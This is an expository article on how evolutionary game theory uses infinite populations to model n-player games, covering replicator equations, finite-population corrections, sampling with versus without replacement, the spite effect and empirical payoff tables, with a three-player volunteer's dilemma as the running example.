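# Using an infinite population to define evolutionary dynamics for n-player games

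## Why a game for n players is given a larger population

Evolutionary game theory studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when individuals meet and play a game, and behaviours with higher payoffs spread. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines the field as population dynamics applied to games. Behaviours can spread because successful animals leave more offspring or because people copy whoever is doing well, and the two processes sometimes lead to the same equations.

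The games often have few players, such as two animals contesting a carcass or three neighbours who each hope that somebody else will call the plumber, but the population is usually infinite. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* opens by noting that many models assume an infinitely large population, usually a continuum. Papers often move from the small game to the infinite population in one sentence. The step deserves more explanation because it replaces one game with another, and a result about the second game need not hold for the first.

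### Three players and nobody else

An n-player game consists of n players, a set of strategies for each, and a rule that turns everyone's choices into payoffs. A *pure strategy* is a single option from a player's set, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over those options. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines a game as *symmetric* if all players have the same options and the same payoff function, and a player's payoff depends only on her own choice and on how many of the others choose each option. A symmetric game with two strategies therefore fits into a table of two rows and n columns.

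The running example is a volunteer's dilemma, a game from Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Diekmann connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders. In the example, three players each gain 4 if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1.

| Volunteers among the other two players | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a volunteer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
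| Payoff to an abstainer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain from volunteering | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Volunteering is worth it only if nobody else does, so neither strategy is best in all circumstances. The game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies (a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone). In each, one player volunteers and the other two abstain. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* points out that players who cannot communicate will struggle to reach such an equilibrium, since everyone would rather be a free rider. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each player volunteers with probability 1/2. Its average payoff is only 3, which any player could have secured by volunteering, compared with 11/3 when exactly one player volunteers. One time in eight, nobody volunteers.

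Suppose a modeller wants to use a differential equation to describe how the share of volunteers evolves. In a group of three, that share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it cannot change by the arbitrarily small amounts the equation requires. It also cannot match the 1/2 of the symmetric equilibrium.

A second problem is that the 0 in the table, which is the reason to volunteer, never enters the comparison between the two types. Whenever the group contains both kinds of player, somebody has volunteered, so every abstainer gets 4 and every volunteer gets 3. If better-paid behaviour spreads, the number of volunteers falls from two to one and then to zero. At zero everyone earns nothing, and there is no volunteer left to imitate. Abstaining becomes risky relative to volunteering only if some abstainers can be in a group without a volunteer while volunteers are playing elsewhere, which requires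 more than three people.

### Drawing the group from a population

The remedy is to treat the three players as a random draw from a much larger population. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) uses a typical set-up, in which each round begins with a group drawn at random from a large, notionally infinite population that is well-mixed, with no neighbourhoods or cliques. Each individual has a pure strategy. The *population state* lists the share of individuals using each strategy. With two strategies, a single number x is enough to describe it, and here x is the share of volunteers.

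In a population of N individuals, the share of volunteers, x, still changes in steps of 1/N. With 3,000 individuals, one switch changes x by a thirtieth of a percentage point, and as N grows the possible states fill the interval from 0 to 1. The group size n stays at three. A player's payoff becomes an average over the groups she might meet. In an infinite population, each of her two co-players is a volunteer with probability x, independently of the other. In a finite population, the probabilities also depend on whether co-players are drawn with or without replacement.

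John Nash had this idea before evolutionary game theory existed. It appears near the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis, as the "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, and in none of his other publications. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the passage. Nash did not require players to know the structure of the game or to have the "inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only learn from experience how well the pure strategies perform. Each position in the game has its own population, each play brings together one random participant from every population, and the strategies have stable average frequencies. Participants in different positions do not collaborate, so the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies.

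The same product applies to n players who randomise independently, so the frequencies in a population can serve as a mixed strategy even if no individual randomises. Nash concluded that if participants learn the average payoffs from experience, they will use only the pure strategies with the highest average payoff, which is the condition for an equilibrium. His argument covers where behaviour can settle but not how it gets there. It also needs care when populations are finite, because some equilibria then have no mass-action counterpart, according to *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011).

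Biologists arrived independently at random matching in large populations, which was the natural interpretation for them from the start. But their standard model for a symmetric game has one population where Nash had n. In the three-player volunteer's dilemma with three populations, the first could consist entirely of volunteers and the other two entirely of abstainers, and nobody would have a reason to change. When a single population supplies all three players, nobody is marked as the designated volunteer, so the three pure equilibria disappear and only the symmetric one remains.

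The population game comes from the three-player game but is a different game. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) defines a *population game* as one that assigns each strategy a payoff that depends on the distribution of strategies in one or more large populations. Random matching is one way to produce such a game. Highway congestion is also a population game, though it isn't built from a game between a small group of drivers. In the three-player game, one person's decision to volunteer can raise both of her companions' payoffs from 0 to 4, but in the infinite population, one person's decision doesn't change x or, therefore, any expected payoff. The population game also can't predict which of three particular flatmates will do the washing-up.

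### The replicator equation

With x free to move smoothly, the modeller can write down a law of motion. The usual choice is the *replicator equation*, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Write V(x) for the expected payoff of a volunteer and A(x) for that of an abstainer. The population average is xV(x) + (1 − x)A(x), so a volunteer's advantage over it is (1 − x)[V(x) − A(x)], and the equation becomes

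dx/dt = x(1 − x)[V(x) − A(x)].

A volunteer always gets 3. An abstainer gets 4 unless both co-players also abstain, which happens with probability (1 − x)². Hence V(x) = 3, A(x) = 4 − 4(1 − x)², and

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[4(1 − x)² − 1].

The share of volunteers stops changing at x = 0 and x = 1, where one of the strategies is absent, and wherever the bracket is zero. The bracket is zero when (1 − x)² = 1/4, which gives x = 1/2, since the other root, 3/2, is not a possible share. At x = 0.1 the bracket is 2.24, so the share rises quickly, and at x = 0.9 it is −0.96, so the share falls. From any mixed starting point the share moves towards 1/2, which is also the probability of volunteering in the symmetric equilibrium of the three-player game.

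One can read this pattern off the bottom row of the payoff table without solving anything. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that if the gains from switching change sign once, from positive to negative, the replicator equation has exactly one interior rest point, which is stable, and both ends are unstable. The row 3, −1, −1 meets this condition. The shortcut is useful because the bracket is in general a polynomial of degree up to n − 1, which can have up to n − 1 roots between 0 and 1, and there is no general formula for these roots when groups have more than five members.

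Changing the group size n changes the strategic problem. For a group of n with the same benefit and cost, the rest point satisfies (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4, so the share of volunteers x is 3/4 in pairs, 1/2 in groups of three and about 0.14 in groups of ten. The chance that a group has no volunteer rises from 1/16 to 1/8 to about 0.21. Raising the population size N is supposed to make the mathematics smoother without changing the strategic problem, but this needs checking.

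### What happens when the population is finite

Checking this requires a model in which N is finite. A common one is the *Moran process*. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) adapts it to games with many players. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and one individual chosen at random dies. The offspring inherits its parent's strategy. The population therefore stays at size N, and the number of volunteers changes by at most one. Suppose half the population volunteers and both strategies have equal fitness. Under the replicator equation, the proportion of volunteers stays constant. In the Moran process, the number of volunteers rises with probability 1/4 and falls with probability 1/4, so it has a probability of 1/2 of changing at the next step.

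Without mutation, a strategy that has died out never returns, so one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. This event is called *fixation*. The *fixation probability* of a strategy is the chance that it takes over, usually starting from a single individual. If payoffs have no effect on reproduction, all N individuals are equally likely to be the ancestor of the eventual population, so a single neutral mutant has fixation probability 1/N. Modellers compare a mutant's fixation probability with 1/N to judge whether selection helps or hinders it.

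The classical test of stability ignores chance. A strategy is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, if, once everyone in an infinite population uses it, any sufficiently rare mutants earn less than the incumbents and so cannot invade. In the volunteer's dilemma, neither pure strategy is an ESS. A rare volunteer among abstainers earns 3 while nearly everyone else earns 0, and a rare abstainer among volunteers earns 4 while the volunteers earn 3. Volunteering with probability 1/2 is an ESS. If mutants volunteer more often than this, they push the overall rate above one half, where abstaining earns more, and the incumbents abstain more than the mutants do. If mutants volunteer less often, they push the rate below one half, where volunteering earns more, and the incumbents volunteer more than the mutants do. In a finite population, even a disadvantaged mutant can reach fixation by chance,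 so stability there has a separate criterion, ESS_N.

### Three separate jobs for one assumption

Modellers use the infinite population for three separate purposes. The first is to make payoffs depend only on the share of each type. This can fail badly in a fixed group. If one of three players volunteers, she has no volunteers among her companions while each abstainer has one, so the two types face different surroundings in the same state. The discrepancy shrinks in a large population because removing one individual hardly alters the pool from which her companions come. The shares then determine a player's expected payoff, but what she actually gets also depends on the luck of her particular groups.

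The second is deterministic motion. Births, deaths and changes of strategy happen at random, but the replicator equation has no randomness in it. By the law of large numbers, this randomness averages out in a large population. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* gives the theorem for a broad class of models in which individuals revise their strategies at random times. For any fixed time span and margin of error, the probability that the random path stays within that margin of the equation's solution for the whole span tends to 1 as N grows.

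The third is long-run prediction, which the theorem does not justify. Sandholm stresses that the result cannot be extended to an infinite horizon. In the running example, the population settles permanently at x = 1/2 under the replicator equation. Under the Moran process without mutation, however, a population of any finite size N ends up all volunteers or all abstainers, both of which are unstable states of the equation. Predicting x = 1/2 as the long-run outcome for a real population therefore requires a further argument, for instance that fixation takes much longer than the period of interest.

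## Computing payoffs: drawing groups with or without replacement

The replicator equation uses the expected payoff of each strategy in each population state. To calculate it, a modeller takes one *focal player* who uses the strategy, multiplies her payoff against each possible combination of strategies among her n − 1 co-players by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results. The payoffs come from the game table. The probabilities depend on how the modeller chooses the co-players, for which there are two common rules.

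In *sampling with replacement*, each group member is drawn independently from the whole population, so the same individual can appear twice. In *sampling without replacement*, the group consists of n different individuals, and each draw changes the odds of the next. The two methods give the same payoffs in an infinite population but different payoffs in a finite one, and for some games this difference changes which behaviour is predicted to spread.

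### The payoff formulas

Write vₖ for the payoff to a volunteer, and aₖ for the payoff to an abstainer, when k of the n − 1 co-players volunteer. Volunteering and abstaining can stand here for any two strategies. With replacement, each co-player volunteers with probability x, whatever the others do, so the number of volunteers among them follows a binomial distribution:

V(x) = Σₖ C(n − 1, k) xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ vₖ

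A(x) = Σₖ C(n − 1, k) xᵏ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ aₖ

The sums run from k = 0 to n − 1, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. In a group of three, the weights on 0, 1 and 2 volunteers among the other two members are (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x². In the running example, these weights give V(x) = 3 and A(x) = 4 − 4(1 − x)², the payoffs used in the previous section's replicator equation.

Without replacement, the modeller has to count heads. Suppose that i of the N individuals are volunteers. A volunteer can meet i − 1 other volunteers and an abstainer can meet i, and both find their co-players among the N − 1 other people. The weights are now hypergeometric:

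V(i) = Σₖ [C(i − 1, k) C(N − i, n − 1 − k) / C(N − 1, n − 1)] vₖ

A(i) = Σₖ [C(i, k) C(N − i − 1, n − 1 − k) / C(N − 1, n − 1)] aₖ

The denominator is the number of possible sets of co-players, and the numerator is the number of those sets with exactly k volunteers. Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013) state these formulas for any game with two strategies in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*. They point out that the formulas require only n ≤ N. The population doesn't have to divide evenly into groups, because each payoff is an average over all the groups a player might join.

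It also makes no difference who convenes the group. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, consider a set-up in which every individual hosts one game and invites n − 1 others at random. Each individual then plays in her own game and as a guest of hosts of both types. Her total payoff is n times the hypergeometric average whichever strategy she uses, so the comparison between strategies is unchanged.

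A small population makes the difference between the two rules visible. Take ten people, three of them volunteers, and groups of three.

| Volunteers among the two co-players | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement, for either type | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.090 |
| Without replacement, for a volunteer | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.028 |
| Without replacement, for an abstainer | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.083 |

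Volunteers and abstainers in the same population state face the same odds when groups are drawn with replacement, but different odds when they are drawn without it. In the first column of the table, the binomial row, which assumes replacement, lies between the rows for volunteers and abstainers without replacement. An abstainer's expected payoff in the volunteer's dilemma is 2.04 with replacement and 2.33 without.

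Games with more than two strategies need only longer versions of the same weights. Suppose there are s strategies with population shares x₁, …, xₛ. With replacement, the probability that the co-players include k₁ users of the first strategy, k₂ of the second and so on is multinomial:

[(n − 1)! / (k₁! k₂! … kₛ!)] x₁^k₁ x₂^k₂ … xₛ^kₛ

Without replacement, the probability is the product of C(number available, number chosen) over all strategies, divided by C(N − 1, n − 1). The number available excludes the focal player, so it is one lower for the focal player's own strategy. In a population of six, say three people use strategy 1, two use strategy 2 and one uses strategy 3. In a group of three, a user of strategy 1 meets one other user of strategy 1 and one user of strategy 2 with probability 1/3 under the multinomial rule and 2/5 without replacement. Recent finite-population models often draw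 groups without replacement. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025), for example, does so for a game with four strategies.

The extra strategies also make the dynamics harder to survey. Gokhale and Traulsen report that an infinite population with s strategies can have up to (n − 1)ˢ⁻¹ separate rest points at which all strategies survive, so three strategies in groups of three can produce four.

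### What replacement buys and what it costs

Drawing with replacement is attractive because it makes the co-players independent of one another and of the focal player, so payoffs depend only on x. Three volunteers among ten people give the same expected payoffs as 300 among 1,000, and the same polynomial in x works for every population size. The hypergeometric payoffs from drawing without replacement are also polynomials, of degree n − 1 in i, but their coefficients change with N.

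Drawing opponents independently also reproduces the payoffs of the original game exactly, because each opponent volunteers with probability x and the binomial weights are the same. In the running example, the two strategies therefore earn the same payoff at x = 1/2 even if the population has only ten members. This match assumes that each individual has a pure strategy. Populations whose members use different mixed strategies need more care. Replacement is also convenient in simulation work, where Wellman and colleagues found that payoff tables for a small number of simulated players can come significantly closer to the infinite-population values with replacement than without it.

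The drawback of drawing with replacement is that an individual can meet herself. In a population of ten with one volunteer, the binomial weights give the volunteer a 19% chance of finding at least one volunteer among her two co-players, although the only one she could find is herself. This doesn't affect her payoff in the volunteer's dilemma, because she earns 3 whoever her co-players are. But an abstainer who can be her own co-player meets abstainers too often, so the formula understates her payoff. In a game where contributions add up, a contributor who meets herself benefits from her own contribution more than once, so the formula overstates the payoff to contributing.

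Both errors flatter the helpful strategy. They also shrink as the population grows, and it is possible to say how fast.

### How far apart the two rules can be

We can bound the difference between the two rules by running both on the same draws, a technique called *coupling*. We first draw n individuals with replacement. If they are all different, we keep the group. If anybody appears twice, we discard the group and draw n different individuals instead. The final group follows the rule without replacement, because every set of n different individuals is equally likely at both stages. It is also the same as the original group unless the original contained a repeat. So the probability of any event, such as "neither co-player volunteers", differs between the two rules by at most the probability of a repeat.

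Any two places hold the same individual with probability 1/N, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places. The probability of at least one repeat is therefore at most

n(n − 1)/(2N).

The argument still works when a given focal player occupies the first place, so it also applies to expected payoffs. An expected payoff can change by at most this probability times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. For the volunteer's dilemma in a population of 100, the probability is at most 0.03. An abstainer earns between 0 and 4, so the error in her expected payoff is at most 0.12. When half the population volunteers, the actual error is 0.03, well below this bound.

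Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the argument to a 1977 note by David Freedman. Their bound is twice as large because they define distance as double the gap in probability. They also note that the bound is close to exact when every individual counts as a separate type. Then a repeat is always noticeable, so the gap between the two rules equals the probability of a repeat. This is the birthday problem, and in a population of 365, a group of 23 drawn with replacement contains a repeat slightly more than half the time.

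Most games have only a few strategies, however, so a repeat often can't be detected from a group's composition. One volunteer counted twice looks the same as two different volunteers. For a population with c types, Diaconis and Freedman proved a second bound in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), which is cn/N when stated as a difference in probability. It grows with n, while the first bound grows with n². With two strategies and groups of 23 from a population of 365, it limits the difference in composition to 0.126, although half of the groups contain a repeat. For two strategies, the first bound is at least as good for groups of up to five, and the second is better for larger groups. The second bound compares whole groups rather than the co-players of a known individual, but fixing the focal player adds only another error of order n/N.

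According to Stam (1978), in *Distance between sampling with and without replacement*, with a fixed number of types the two rules converge as N grows if and only if n/N goes to zero. If each group is a tenth of the population, the distributions do not converge, however large the population becomes. Whether this difference changes behaviour depends on the game, and its effects are very different in the next two games.

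### The linear public goods game

In a *public goods game*, each of n players decides whether to contribute an amount c to a common pot. All n players, including those who paid nothing, then share r times the pot equally. A contributor gets back rc/n from her own contribution. In the linear version, r is constant, so each contribution is worth the same to the group regardless of how many others contribute.

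When groups are drawn with replacement, contributors and free riders expect the same number of contributors among their co-players, (n − 1)x. Their expected payoffs therefore differ only because of the contributor's own contribution, which costs c and returns rc/n to the contributor. Contributors earn more if r exceeds n.

Without replacement, a free rider expects (n − 1)i/(N − 1) contributors among her co-players, and a contributor expects (n − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1), because she can't be one of them. She loses (n − 1)/(N − 1) of a contribution on average, and each contribution is worth rc/n to her. Her advantage over a free rider becomes

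(rc/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1) − c.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, derive this expression from the hypergeometric sums. It doesn't depend on i, so one strategy earns more in every mixed state. Contributing pays better than free riding only if

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n).

The table gives this threshold for groups of five, and then compares what happens if groups grow along with the population.

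| Population size N | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 5: r must exceed | 9 | 6.33 | 5.21 | 5.02 |
| The same threshold divided by n | 1.80 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| Groups of N/2: threshold divided by n | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.998 |

The accuracy of the binomial formula depends on the ratio of n to N as well as on N. For groups of five, the threshold falls towards 5, the value with replacement, as N grows. But if groups always contain half the population, the threshold moves away from n towards 2n, so adding people makes the formula slightly less accurate.

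An error in the threshold can reverse the forecast for the entire population. With n = 5, N = 20, r = 6 and c = 1, contributors earn 0.2 more than free riders in every state under the binomial payoffs, so the replicator equation predicts universal contribution. Under the hypergeometric payoffs they earn 0.05 less, and the same equation predicts universal free riding. The coupling bound, n(n − 1)/(2N), is 0.5 here, which is too large to guarantee that the two sets of payoffs are close.

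At N = 5 there is no threshold. Everybody is in every group and receives the same share of the same pot, so contributors are c worse off than free riders for any r. Hauert and McAvoy describe why contributors can do better in larger populations. Free riders do better inside any mixed group, but contributors can still earn more on average across the population, because some of them play in groups made up entirely of contributors while some free riders play only with other free riders. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the total. When the group is the whole population, it cannot consist of a single type as long as both types are present.

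The effect of leaving oneself out of the draw is easiest to see in groups of two. In the *donation game*, a two-player game in which a cooperator pays c to give her partner b, a cooperator earns c less than a defector when groups are drawn with replacement. Nguyen and colleagues find that she earns c + b/(N − 1) less without replacement. The extra b/(N − 1) is what a cooperator would have received, on average, from being her own partner.

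The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) also appears in the snowdrift game, another dilemma about contributions. For this game, Molina and Earn (2024) found in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability* that the infinite-population prediction fails once groups exceed a critical proportion of the population.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The running example is more forgiving. A volunteer earns 3 under either rule, so only the abstainer's payoff changes. She earns 4 unless both co-players abstain. In a population with i volunteers there are N − i − 1 other abstainers, which gives

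A(i) = 4 − 4 × (N − i − 1)(N − i − 2) / [(N − 1)(N − 2)].

The two strategies earn the same when the fraction equals 1/4. Solving the quadratic and dividing i by N gives the balance point.

| Population size N | Abstainer's payoff when half volunteer | Balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.423 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 0.462 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 0.4925 |
| Infinite, or any N with replacement | 3.00 | 0.5 |

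In a population of four with two volunteers, an abstainer has only one fellow abstainer. At least one of her two co-players must therefore be a volunteer, so she always earns 4. As the population grows, she becomes more likely to be grouped with two other abstainers.

For all but the smallest populations, the balance point is close to 1/2 − 3/(4N), so the balanced number of volunteers is about three quarters of a person below half, whether the population has ten members or 10,000. Drawing with replacement therefore misplaces the balance by less than one volunteer. A modeller who wants to know roughly how many people volunteer can ignore that error in a population of 100, but probably not in a population of ten. With four volunteers in ten, volunteering is slightly ahead, by 0.11. With five, it is behind by 0.33, although the binomial formula has the two strategies level.

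The balance point shifts because a player can't meet herself and because her two co-players must be different people. With only the first restriction, the balance condition would be [(N − i − 1)/(N − 1)]² = 1/4, and the balance point would be 1/2 − 1/(2N), or 0.45 in a population of ten. That accounts for about two thirds of the shift. The second restriction accounts for the rest, because it makes an abstainer less likely to draw two more abstainers.

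The same formula covers the original fixed group of three, where volunteering dies out. Adding a fourth person to the population changes this. With one volunteer among the four, an abstainer is in a group without her a third of the time and earns 2.67 on average, which is less than the volunteer earns. Random matching can therefore sustain volunteering in a very small population, although at a lower rate than the infinite model predicts.

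### The spite effect

In both games, leaving the focal player out of the draw hurts the type that benefits others, because each player is then slightly less likely to meet its own type. For any one place in the group, the chance of meeting a volunteer is (i − 1)/(N − 1) for a volunteer and i/(N − 1) for an abstainer. The difference is only 1/(N − 1), but it means that the benefits volunteers or contributors provide go slightly more often to the other type.

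Selection then rewards some behaviour that lowers the individual's own payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, describe spite, in the biologist W. D. Hamilton's sense, as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. Free riding can be spiteful in this sense. In the public goods game with n = 5, N = 10, c = 1 and r = 7, a player who withholds her contribution saves 1 but loses her 1.4 share of the return, so she is 0.4 worse off. Her four co-players lose 1.4 each, a total of 5.6, or 0.62 on average across the nine other people in the population. Her payoff therefore rises by 0.22 relative to their average. This happens whenever r lies between n and n(N − 1)/(N − n), which is the range where the two sampling rules give different predictions.

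In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) extended the ESS to finite populations and found that a player of such a strategy acts both to raise her own payoff and to lower those of her competitors. The smaller the population, the stronger this tendency. It doesn't require malice, because in a small population lowering everybody else's payoff is a second way of getting ahead of the average.

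The name *spite effect* comes from Forber and Smead, who published a model of it in 2014. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) analyses and extends that model. Individuals meet in pairs. A prosocial individual raises her partner's payoff from a baseline of 1 to *b*, and a spiteful individual withholds this benefit and loses *a* by doing so. Spite therefore yields *a* less than prosocial behaviour against either kind of partner, but without replacement, selection still favours it when *b* > *a*(*N* − 1) + 1. With *a* = 0.1, that means *b* above 3.4 in a population of 25 and above 10.9 in a population of 100. Increasing *b* helps spite because a prosocial individual cannot meet herself, and so misses a larger benefit.

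When Forber and Smead put the focal individual back into the draw, selection did not favour spite for any positive a. Spite still took over some populations in their simulations, and the proportion rose towards one half as b increased. Heydon attributes this to chance, because when b is very large, a fixed cost of 0.1 hardly changes relative fitness and either type is about equally likely to take over. The sampling rule therefore explains only part of the success of spite in small populations.

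The volunteer's dilemma shows how strongly the effect can set selection against self-interest. Suppose five of ten people volunteer. A volunteer earns 3 and would earn 2.89 if she stopped volunteering. An abstainer earns 3.33 and would earn 3 by volunteering. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game that the ten people play through random matching. Selection still tends to move the population away from it, because abstainers earn more than volunteers and their behaviour spreads, even though each volunteer who stops volunteering lowers her own payoff.

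An infinite population removes this conflict because one individual's choice no longer affects anyone else's average payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz note that spite therefore cannot evolve under the standard replicator dynamic, whose evolutionarily stable strategies are payoff-maximising equilibria of the underlying game. Using binomial payoffs in a finite population also rules out spite, so a modeller who suspects that spite matters, because groups take up a large part of a small population, has to compute payoffs without replacement.

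## Computing payoffs from a table of simulated games

The payoff formulas need a payoff for every possible group. In the volunteer's dilemma, these payoffs follow from the rules of the game. Nobody can write them down for a stock market or a series of auctions in which each player follows a program that reacts to the others. But a modeller can run the programs against each other many times and average the payoffs. This approach is called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*.

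In a symmetric game, only the number of players using each strategy matters, so the averages fit into a *heuristic payoff table*, which has one row for each way of dividing n players among the strategies. With s strategies, there are C(n + s − 1, n) rows. Six players and three strategies need 28 rows, whereas a table that recorded each player's strategy would need 3⁶ = 729. Researchers at IBM introduced the format in 2002, in a study of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents.

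Wellman and colleagues build such a table for three players who bid for three goods auctioned one after another. Each player bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of her winnings. The researchers simulate each of the ten possible combinations of fractions 10,000 times.

| Players bidding 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 | Payoff to 0.7 |
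|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | – | – | 22.0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 0, 2, 1 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0, 3, 0 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 1, 0, 2 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 2, 0, 1 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 3, 0, 0 | 51.5 | – | – |

The table's entries are noisy estimates, which limits what can be concluded from them. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if no entry is off by more than ε, then at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game no player could gain more than 2ε by deviating in the true game. Running more simulations makes the equilibrium more reliable because it reduces the error in the entries.

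### From the table to the next population state

Suppose a third of the population uses each bidding strategy. The expected payoff of bidding 0.3 is the sum of a 0.3 bidder's payoffs in the rows that include one, each weighted by the probability of drawing her two co-players. In the row with one player of each kind, her co-players bid 0.5 and 0.7. That pair occurs with probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and her payoff is 32.0, so the row contributes 2/9 × 32.0. Adding up the rows gives 38.8 for bidding 0.3, and the same calculation gives 37.2 for bidding 0.5 and 25.5 for bidding 0.7.

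In general, if a row has k₁, …, kₛ players using strategies 1 to s and pays uⱼ to strategy j, then the expected payoff of strategy j is the sum, over all rows with kⱼ ≥ 1, of

[(n − 1)! / (k₁! … (kⱼ − 1)! … kₛ!)] × x₁^k₁ … xⱼ^(kⱼ − 1) … xₛ^kₛ × uⱼ.

This is the multinomial rule for drawing groups with replacement, with the focal player taken out of the count.

The second step moves the population. Wellman and colleagues use a version of the replicator equation that proceeds in steps:

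new share = old share × [1 + α(payoff of the strategy − population average)].

The constant α sets the step size. In the auction example the population's average payoff is 33.8, and with α = 0.01 the three equal shares become 35.0%, 34.4% and 30.6%. The modeller then recomputes the payoffs and repeats, usually until the shares barely change.

If α is too large, the process may not converge. In the volunteer's dilemma, each step multiplies a small deviation from x = 1/2 by 1 − α, so the deviation dies out if α is below 2, but each step overshoots by more than the last if α is above 2. The right α also depends on the units of the payoffs. Even with small steps the process may cycle, so Wellman and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points and checking the final *regret*, the most that any player could gain by switching strategies.

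### Replicators in place of an infinite population

The shares in this procedure can describe one player's mixed strategy or an infinite population. Wellman and colleagues also construct a finite substitute for the infinite population, with N *replicators* from which n are drawn to play. (They write p for N.) The finite population has its own payoff table, with one row per population state, and each entry averages a replicator's payoff over the groups it might join.

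Their example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Wellman and colleagues give the full tables for two, six and ten replicators. These are the entries when half the population cooperates:

| Replicators | Cooperator, without replacement | Cooperator, with replacement | Defector, without replacement | Defector, with replacement |
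|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 3.22 | 3 |
| Infinite | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

With two replicators and sampling without replacement, the population is just the original pair of players. The cooperator can only meet the defector, so she gets 0. In a population of N replicators, the cooperator gets 1.5/(N − 1) less than in an infinite population, and the defector gets 2/(N − 1) more. Both differences shrink as N grows.

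With replacement, the payoffs already match the infinite population at N = 2, because replicators can play against themselves.

### A second formula with a different answer

For the infinite population, Wellman and colleagues offer a second way to compute the expected payoff, which they present as an alternative to the first. Let P be the probability that a whole group of n, drawn at random, matches a given row:

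P = [n! / (k₁! … kₛ!)] × x₁^k₁ … xₛ^kₛ.

The expected payoff of strategy j is the sum of each row's payoff uⱼ times its probability P, taken over the rows that contain j and divided by the total probability of those rows.

The two formulas give different payoffs. At an even split in the prisoner's dilemma, four ordered pairs are equally likely: two cooperators, a cooperator and a defector in either order, and two defectors. Three of these pairs contain a cooperator, and the second formula averages the cooperator payoffs from each pair, 3, 0 and 0, to get 1. But the first pair contains two cooperators, who each get 3. Averaging over the four cooperators instead of the three pairs gives 6/4 = 1.5, which matches the first formula. For a defector, the second formula gives 3.67, but the correct value is 3.

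The slip resembles estimating how crowded students' classes are by averaging over classes, when more students sit in the big ones. A group with three users of a strategy accounts for three times as many of its users' experiences as a group with one. The correction is to multiply each row's probability by kⱼ, the number of its players who use the strategy:

payoff of strategy j = Σ P kⱼ uⱼ / Σ P kⱼ.

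The denominator is n times xⱼ, and the factorials then reduce to those in the first formula.

*Evolutionary Game-Theoretical Analysis for General Multiplayer Asymmetric Games* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) had already reported the error, with the same prisoner's dilemma and the same wrong values. The paper traces the error to Tuyls and colleagues, who explain the division as a way to leave out rows in which the strategy is absent. Those rows should be left out, but the weights on the remaining rows are still wrong.

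*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier version with a further problem. It divides by 1 − (1 − xⱼ)ˢ, where s is the number of strategies. The exponent should be n, the number of players drawn, since 1 − (1 − xⱼ)ⁿ is the probability that a group contains at least one player using strategy j. The two expressions are equal in a game with two players and two strategies, but the paper's example table has three strategies and six players. In the three-player volunteer's dilemma, the formula as printed gives a rare volunteer a payoff close to 4.5, although nobody in that game can get more than 4. This may be only a misprint, and the authors' software may have used a different formula.

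### How far the predictions move

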